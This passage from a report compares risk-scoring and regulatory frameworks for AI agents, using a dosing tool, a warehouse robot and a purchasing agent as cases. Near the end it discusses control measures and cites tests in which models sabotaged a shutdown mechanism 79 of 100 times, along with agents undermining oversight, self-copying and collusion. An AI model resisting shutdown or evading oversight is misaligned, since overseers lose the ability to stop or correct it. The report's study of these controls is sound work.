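| The supplier or another organisation that publishes the score | Whether the danger to people or the environment is "present" or "negligible" | None |
| The owner of the affected system | Whether an attack on the system's integrity or availability could injure someone | Can raise it |

CERT/CC's *Safety* defines the supplier's two options using the harm categories in the safety standard IEC 61508. "Present" covers harm from marginal to catastrophic. The owner's option affects the score more because it puts the flaw in the most severe of three levels for effects on other systems. Those levels help sort flaws into 270 groups with preset scores. The calculation then adjusts those scores for differences within each group, as *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) explains.

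Leaving this judgement to the owner makes sense because a flaw in an infusion pump could kill a patient on a hospital ward but not in a training room. However, the owner then has to assess the risk, and many people never look beyond the published score. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that NVD supplies only the base metrics, which describe the flaw itself, and not the safety fields set by the owner and the supplier.

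*Critical CVEs, CVSS v4, and the Adoption Gap No One Talks About* (Garrity) reports that only 25.9% of the 43,002 flaws published in 2025 up to early December had a CVSS version 4.0 score. NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, two of the largest sources of scores, rarely supplied one. The reasons people commonly give for not adopting version 4.0 are limited resources, the cost of changing their tools, and a belief that it adds little.

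Nearly half of the flaws with a version 4.0 score came from one source, VulDB, which consistently recorded no effect on other systems. That may be reasonable for an organisation that can't see where customers use a product, but it leaves out the effects on people. There seems to be no public count of how often suppliers or owners complete the safety fields. In July 2026, *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL* still described the practical use of the supplier's field as limited.

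### Accuracy, comparability and adoption

| Remedy | Accuracy | Comparability | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate robot score | Counts injury, but gives a slow robot and an industrial arm the same 10 | Scores do not match CVSS scores | Little sign of use beyond its makers |
| Medical questions for CVSS | Participants preferred the new ratings, but only six real flaws were rescored | Same formula and scale | FDA approval, but no usage figures |
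| Safety fields in CVSS 4.0 | Can count injury if the owner records it | Same scale, but depends on who completed the fields | Version 4.0 scores for about a quarter of flaws published in 2025 |

MITRE's approach looks the most promising for agents. It used medical knowledge that the general standard lacked, and hospitals could still list the result with their other CVSS scores. Its main weakness is that the same score can mean different things for different systems. A 7.5 for an anaesthesia machine may reflect a danger to someone's life, while a 7.5 for a website may mean that an attacker can change its pages.

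A general rubric for agents could also use answers to questions to determine scores, as MITRE's method does. ARC already has extra prompts for coding assistants, but the answers don't determine any score. For a purchasing agent, one question might be whether it can complete a payment without approval, and a yes would automatically give it a 3 for action authority. The number of payments it can make per minute could go in the extended record, where a reviewer would see it even if the rubric had no dimension for speed.

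The safety fields in version 4.0 are optional, and a rubric with an excellent measure of injury could still rank robots badly if most assessors left it blank. CISA's method for deciding which flaws to fix first, which *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL* also describes, makes safety a separate branch of a decision tree, so an assessor has to consider it to reach an answer.

### Scoring a flaw and scoring an agent

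CVSS scores one flaw at a time, whereas an agent's tier is supposed to reflect the whole system. An agent can also be dangerous without having a security flaw for CVSS to score. For example, the dosing tool can recommend a fatal dose because its training data included too few patients with kidney disease, and the purchasing agent can order 500 chairs because it misread a message. Even for security flaws, CVSS measures severity and "is not a measure of risk", according to NVD.

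Adding up the flaws would not solve this. Suppose one robot has ten flaws that each score 5.0 and another has a single flaw that scores 9.0. The scores don't show which robot is more dangerous, because an attacker might combine several of the first robot's flaws to gain control of it, or all ten might be harmless in practice. FDA notes that there is no well-accepted way to combine the risks of separate flaws into a measure of a system's resilience, and it considers MITRE's method unsuitable for attacks that chain several flaws.

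People can also fix a flaw, after which its score no longer matters. But a purchasing agent can't do its job without the power to spend money, so people can't remove that risk in the same way. They have to decide how much of that power is acceptable and keep checking how the agent uses it.

The most important difference may be that an agent's score depends heavily on information only its owner can supply, which is the kind that CVSS users most often leave out. The CVSS base score describes features of a flaw that stay the same wherever the software runs, so one organisation can calculate it for everybody. Much less about an agent stays the same, because spending limits and the quality of human review vary from owner to owner.

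## How laws and standards combine common rules with specific ones

Standards bodies had to choose between common and specific rules long before anyone scored the risks of AI agents. An emergency stop should work in much the same way on every machine, but a rule about hand guards makes sense for a chainsaw and not for a lift. Most standards bodies therefore use layers, where general rules apply by default and more specific rules can replace or add to them.

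Laws and standards differ in what they classify. Machine-safety standards classify products, and the EU's AI Act classifies products and uses. NIST's risk framework sets out a process for organisations and doesn't rate individual systems, while newer guidance on agents focuses mostly on what an agent can do. A purchasing agent can therefore be risky under one framework and fall outside another, even if assessors apply both correctly.

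### General and specific machine standards

ISO and its European counterparts sort machine-safety standards into three types:

| Type | What it covers | Example | Use for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Principles for all machinery | ISO 12100 | A method for finding hazards and reducing risk |
| B | One safety topic or device found on many machines | ISO 13849, on safety-related controls | A scale for the reliability of the circuit that stops the robot |
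| C | One kind of machine | ISO 3691-4, on driverless industrial trucks | The safety functions it needs and how reliable each must be |

If a type C standard differs from a type A or type B standard, the type C standard prevails for machines built to it. This makes sense because the type C committee has studied the hazards of those particular machines.

The general standards still matter. Under ISO 12100, designers first remove the hazard if they can, then add guards or other protective devices, and rely on warnings only for the risk that remains. The same order would suit the purchasing agent. Its owner would first consider removing its power to make bank transfers, then set a spending limit, and only then rely on a warning to the clerk.

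Type C standards also use scales defined in type B standards. ISO 13849 grades safety functions from performance level a to e by how often they fail dangerously, and ISO 3691-4 specifies the level that each function on a driverless truck needs. Level d means the same range of failure rates on a truck as on a metal press, although different committees decided where to require it. In a layered framework for agents, the common core could similarly define what a reversibility score of 3 means, and specialists in robots or payments could decide what controls that score requires.

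The hierarchy is less helpful for new machines. Two-legged robots have no finished type C standard, so their makers have to rely on general standards and their own risk assessments. The hierarchy doesn't cover the dosing tool or the purchasing agent, because they are not machinery.

Several industry standards are based on IEC 61508, the source of the safety integrity levels for the robot's bumper circuit. Their committees kept its general method, which follows a safety function from the first hazard analysis to the equipment's disposal, and adapted the rest. IEC 61511 covers chemical plants and similar industries, IEC 62061 covers machinery, and ISO 26262 covers road vehicles. IEC 61508 does not cover medical equipment that complies with IEC 60601, a separate family of standards.

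Adapting a parent standard can make comparison harder. IEC 62061 kept the parent's integrity levels, while ISO 26262 introduced its own to account for whether a driver could prevent the accident. The new levels suit cars better, but the two scales have no official conversion, so a buyer can't tell from the levels alone whether a car's brake controller or a factory's is less likely to fail.

### The AI Act's two routes to high risk

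The AI Act uses a legal definition, not a scoring formula, to decide which systems are high-risk. Most high-risk systems face the same requirements, which cover risk management, training data, documentation, logs, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and security. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these requirements apply to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever the companies are based.

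The Act's specific rules determine which systems are high risk. Under one of these rules, an AI system is high risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by a law listed in the Act's Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

The other route is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, access to credit and law enforcement. Data Protection Report (2026) describes systems for these uses as standalone, in contrast to AI embedded in a product. A developer can claim an exemption by arguing that a listed system does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people.

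The dates in the table come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026.

| Agent | Route | Probable result | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing tool | Product (medical device) | High risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Warehouse robot | Product (machinery) | High risk if AI performs a safety function and the robot needs outside assessment | By 2 August 2028, through machinery law |
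| Purchasing agent | Neither | Not high risk | – |
| Agent that assesses people for loans | Listed use | High risk | 2 December 2027 |

The Act mainly protects health, safety and fundamental rights, so a company's loss of $48,000 to fake invoices doesn't make its purchasing agent high risk. The Cloud Security Alliance's formula produced almost the reverse result, giving the purchasing agent three times the dosing tool's score. The results are compatible because the formula helps companies decide how to control their own systems, while the Act mostly addresses harm to other people.

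Under the listed-use route, a change of task can affect a system's risk classification more than a change in capability. If a bank used the purchasing agent's software to decide which consumers get loans, the system would become high risk even if it moved less money. An assessor who scored only permissions and payment limits could miss this change.

The Omnibus also takes a layered approach to the outside bodies that assess high-risk systems. Each body applies for codes that describe what it is competent to assess. Some codes cover products, such as medical devices, and others cover types of technology, such as systems that process images. "Agentic AI" appears under a technology code for emerging types of AI, so a body that wanted to assess an agentic dosing tool might need both that code and the medical-device code. This is a sensible way to handle agents that cross categories, because the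 assessor has to understand both the technology and the setting in which it can cause harm.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the high-risk requirements. Those for listed uses moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Union attributed the delays to late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities. Some other parts of the Act already apply, including all of its bans, but the Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

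Some systems will have longer to comply. If a developer has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. A dosing tool that goes on sale in July 2028 could qualify for this exemption. Developers update AI software often, so the exemption may not last long, but it also gives them a reason to describe an update as minor. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

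The largest change for the robot is that its AI requirements will come mainly from machinery law instead of directly from the AI Act. Annex I lists product laws in two sections. Products covered by Section A, such as medical devices, must meet the AI Act's requirements as well as those of their own law. For products covered by Section B, only a few provisions of the Act apply directly, and lawmakers put the AI requirements into the product law. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body concerned with occupational risks, says the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs safety functions in machines.

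The European Commission must therefore add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements, provide a consistent level of protection, and apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards under the Machinery Regulation are ready, manufacturers can rely on those developed for the AI Act.

The Omnibus also revised the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software meant solely for convenience, efficiency or automation unrelated to safety does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

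A neural network that detects people and triggers the robot's brakes is clearly a safety component. The network that steers the robot is harder to classify. Its purpose is to move shelves, but a steering error could injure someone. If a separate scanner reliably stops the robot, the manufacturer might argue that a steering failure wouldn't endanger anyone. An assessor could reply that the scanner covers some hazards, such as a person in front of the robot, but not others, such as a load that tips over in a sharp turn.

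For products that stay in Section A, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's requirements it can limit because the product law already gives equal or better protection. These limits are not supposed to lower the overall level of protection, but they might spare the dosing tool's developer from preparing two versions of the same risk assessment.

### The dispute over leaving machines to machinery law

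The European Union justifies the move by citing possible overlap between the two laws, the specific nature of machinery, and the need for simpler rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the vote, says the Omnibus helps companies comply while keeping the Act's main provisions and its risk-based approach. The move also makes sense from an engineering standpoint. The danger from a neural network that misses a crouching worker depends on the robot's speed, weight and brakes, so one team can reasonably assess the network and the robot together under one law.

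*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, argues against the change. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver stops the truck just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

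Ståhl and Romani argue that moving machinery creates a needless risk because the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work. The European Union's own Omnibus partly supports them, since it says that the Act's requirements complement product law without duplicating it and that companies can include AI risks in their existing risk assessments. The overlap therefore looks less serious than the case for moving machinery suggests. But the high-risk requirements have never applied, so nobody knows how much duplicate work they would have caused.

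Their complaint that workers face a two-year gap needs some qualification. Under the new dates, the Act's requirements for products would not have applied before August 2028 even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The postponement delays workers' protection by a year, and the move to machinery law delays it further only if the Commission is late. In that case, dosing tools would have to meet AI-specific requirements while robots did not. The Commission can't leave the work until July 2028, because Parliament and the member states have at least two months to object.

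Ståhl and Romani also say that machinery law has no equivalent to the Act's requirements on matters such as data, bias and quality management. The Machinery Regulation already requires outside assessment of some machines whose safety functions use "self-evolving" machine learning. It is less clear whether this includes a network that stops learning before the machine is sold. Outside assessment doesn't replace a rule on training data, because the assessor needs criteria for judging the data.

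The new machinery requirements must cover logs, quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reports. If the Commission includes these properly, the forklift driver should have a record of what went wrong. However, the Omnibus doesn't require the Commission to carry over the Act's duties for employers who use high-risk systems, such as informing workers before introducing one. The Machinery Regulation mainly binds manufacturers and sellers. Other workplace safety laws still apply to employers, but the loss of these duties is more certain than the possible gap in time.

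Other critics think the Omnibus changed too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time. Whether that is true for machinery depends on the rules the Commission writes. Manufacturers will face much the same obligations under a different law if it copies the Act's requirements in full, but the unions' concern will be justified if it weakens them. The test of a "consistent" level of protection doesn't determine which will happen, because the Omnibus gives no way to measure it.

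### Rules for an organisation's process

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in 2023, sets out four tasks for organisations: govern (assign responsibilities), map (describe a system and who it could affect), measure (test and track its risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). The framework is voluntary, sets no tiers for AI systems and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

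The three agents go through the same process with different content. Under "measure", a hospital could record how often doctors accept wrong doses, a warehouse could count dangerous failures per hour, and a purchasing department could estimate how much money it would lose before anyone noticed. The common process helps ensure that somebody asks about each agent's risks, but it doesn't make the results comparable, because two companies could follow it faithfully and put identical robots in different tiers.

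ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, specifies a management system for AI that includes policies, risk and impact assessments, and regular reviews. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. The standard calls for risk assessments that give consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated, but it leaves the method to the organisation and sets no score for an agent. A certificate therefore shows that a company has a process for assessing its purchasing agent, but not that the agent is low risk.

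NIST adds specific guidance through profiles, which apply a general framework to a particular technology or setting. It published one for generative AI in 2024. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, applies NIST's separate cybersecurity framework to AI. Profiles keep the framework's headings, so a company can add one without replacing its existing process.

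NIST does not seem to have published a profile for agents by early December 2026. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, announced in February, supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). This work could help a seller verify which agent is placing an order, but it doesn't provide a method for rating the agent.

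On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the general framework for public comment. The draft is called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 because an executive order in September told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". An illustration with the announcement shows the same four functions, so existing profiles may be fairly easy to adapt.

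### Security controls for one agent or several

NIST is also writing overlays, which adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to particular systems. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers. DHInsights gives credit underwriting as an example of predictive AI and coding assistants as an example of single agents. Multi-agent systems coordinate several agents to finish a complex task.

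These categories don't match the division into advice, movement and payment. The dosing tool could fall under predictive AI or generative assistants, depending on its technology. The purchasing agent would count as a single agent until it started passing work to other agents. A warehouse robot could also be a single agent, or part of a multi-agent system if it coordinated with other robots. In either case, the controls would concern information security more than brakes.

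The number of agents is a reasonable basis for choosing security controls. If a purchasing agent delegates orders to three other agents, its owner has to decide what access each one gets and whether the agents can trust one another's messages. The same questions arise whether the agents move money or, like robots, move objects.

The work is at an early stage. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. It had posted no draft for single agents or multi-agent systems when it updated the project page in October.

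The overlays will add to a system that already has common tiers. A federal standard from 2004, FIPS 199, tells US agencies to rate the harm that could follow if an information system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. It describes several types of harm at each level, including these two:

| Level | Financial loss | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor | Minor |
| Moderate | Significant | Significant, but no death or life-threatening injury |
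| High | Major | Severe, including death or life-threatening injury |

A companion standard sets the system's overall level at the highest of its three ratings, as ARC in effect does. The level determines a starting set of controls, which an agency can adjust with an overlay.

Each level in FIPS 199 describes both financial loss and injury, so an agency that ran both a robot and a payment agent could rate them on one scale. The descriptions are vague, with no figure for "major" financial loss, and people could reasonably disagree about whether any sum belongs at the same level as a death. But because the comparison is explicit, readers can challenge it.

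The scheme's main limit is that, like CVSS, it covers only security problems. It would classify an attacker's change to the doses in the hospital's tool as a loss of integrity, but it would not cover a fatal dose caused by gaps in the training data.

Regulators in a single industry can add another layer of guidance. The OCC's framework for bank examiners has 16 components, such as privacy, testing and resilience, which supplement banks' existing controls. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. An error by a payment agent would count towards the bank's operational or compliance risk, alongside similar errors by staff or ordinary software. It is therefore easier to compare the agent with the bank's other risks than with a hospital's dosing tool, and banks probably need the first comparison more often.

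### Berkeley's profile for agents

In February 2026, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, an extension of NIST's framework. It covers dangers that general frameworks tend to neglect, such as agents undermining oversight, copying themselves or colluding with one another.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* describes several of the controls the profile recommends. Organisations should give each agent one of six autonomy levels and only the permissions it needs. A person should check on the agent after it has run unsupervised for a set time, made a set number of calls to other software, or requested something outside its scope. Organisations should also have automatic and manual ways to shut it down. The profile advises treating agents as untrusted,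 and cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100.

Stanford Law School calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework of its kind, but argues that its controls assume an agent that pauses between steps, keeps to a fixed scope, and can be stopped as a single unit. An agent may search, retrieve data and delegate work in one continuous run, so it may make the important decisions before it reaches a checkpoint. Shutting down one agent also doesn't stop other agents it has already given tasks to. Stanford Law School prefers controls that take effect before an agent acts, such as approval for sensitive actions, filters that block prohibited ones, and limits on speed and spending.

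The timing objection is persuasive for payments. Suppose the purchasing agent makes thirty $200 payments a minute and a person checks on it after every 100 payments. The company could pay out $20,000 before the first check, which would come after just over three minutes. A limit on total spending, one of the controls Stanford Law School recommends, could stop the agent sooner.

Agents' work can be divided into steps for review, although the criticism suggests otherwise. Software agents generally act through separate calls to tools, and the company can intercept a call before it takes effect. The approval gates that Stanford Law School favours also depend on being able to do this. Some of the profile's triggers, such as a request outside the agent's scope, could also apply before the agent acts. Stanford Law School is promoting its own catalogue of 48 controls as the alternative, but presents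 no test of whether they would work better against an agent that resists shutdown.

Neither set of controls applies equally well to all three agents. A person can't approve each of a robot's movements in time to protect someone in the aisle, so the filter has to be automatic, like the scanner that triggers the brakes. With the dosing tool, a doctor already has to approve every dose, and the danger is that the doctor approves without checking. An assessment can use "human approval" as a common heading, but it needs separate evidence that approval works for each kind of agent.

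### Government guidance for all agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations assess and limit risks in advance, make people accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. Its risk factors apply to every agent and include the field of use, access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether the agent can change things or only read them, whether its actions are reversible, its autonomy, and the complexity of its task.

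The field of use is particularly helpful for the dosing tool, because it distinguishes the tool from an office-policy chatbot with nearly the same capabilities. For the purchasing agent, the ability to make payments and the difficulty of reversing them would probably matter most. The factors suit the robot less well, because they don't include its weight, speed or distance from people. An assessor could consider those under the field of use, but would need a machine standard to know what to measure.

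The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) is joint guidance from six security agencies in Canada, Australia, the United States, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It sorts risks into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The categories apply to all agents the guidance covers, which are mainly systems based on large language models. A warehouse robot would fall largely outside the guidance if it used conventional navigation software, but could be covered if a language model controlled it.

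The joint guidance is more cautious than Singapore's framework. Singapore asks organisations to choose suitable uses and limit what agents can do, which leaves room for riskier uses with stronger controls. The six agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, such as dropping a process that adds little value.

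Read literally, that advice would rule out an agentic dosing tool, because it handles medical records and could contribute to a death. It might allow a purchasing agent that orders stationery from approved suppliers under a low total spending limit, but not one with access to the company's main bank account. The agencies are more cautious partly because their job is to protect networks and critical infrastructure, not to weigh a hospital's possible benefits from faster prescribing.

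A company that wants to follow the joint guidance first has to decide which tasks are low risk. Singapore's factors are a useful checklist, but there is no formula for combining them. Two companies could therefore agree that an agent's payments are hard to reverse and its task is simple, and still disagree about whether it is safe enough to use.
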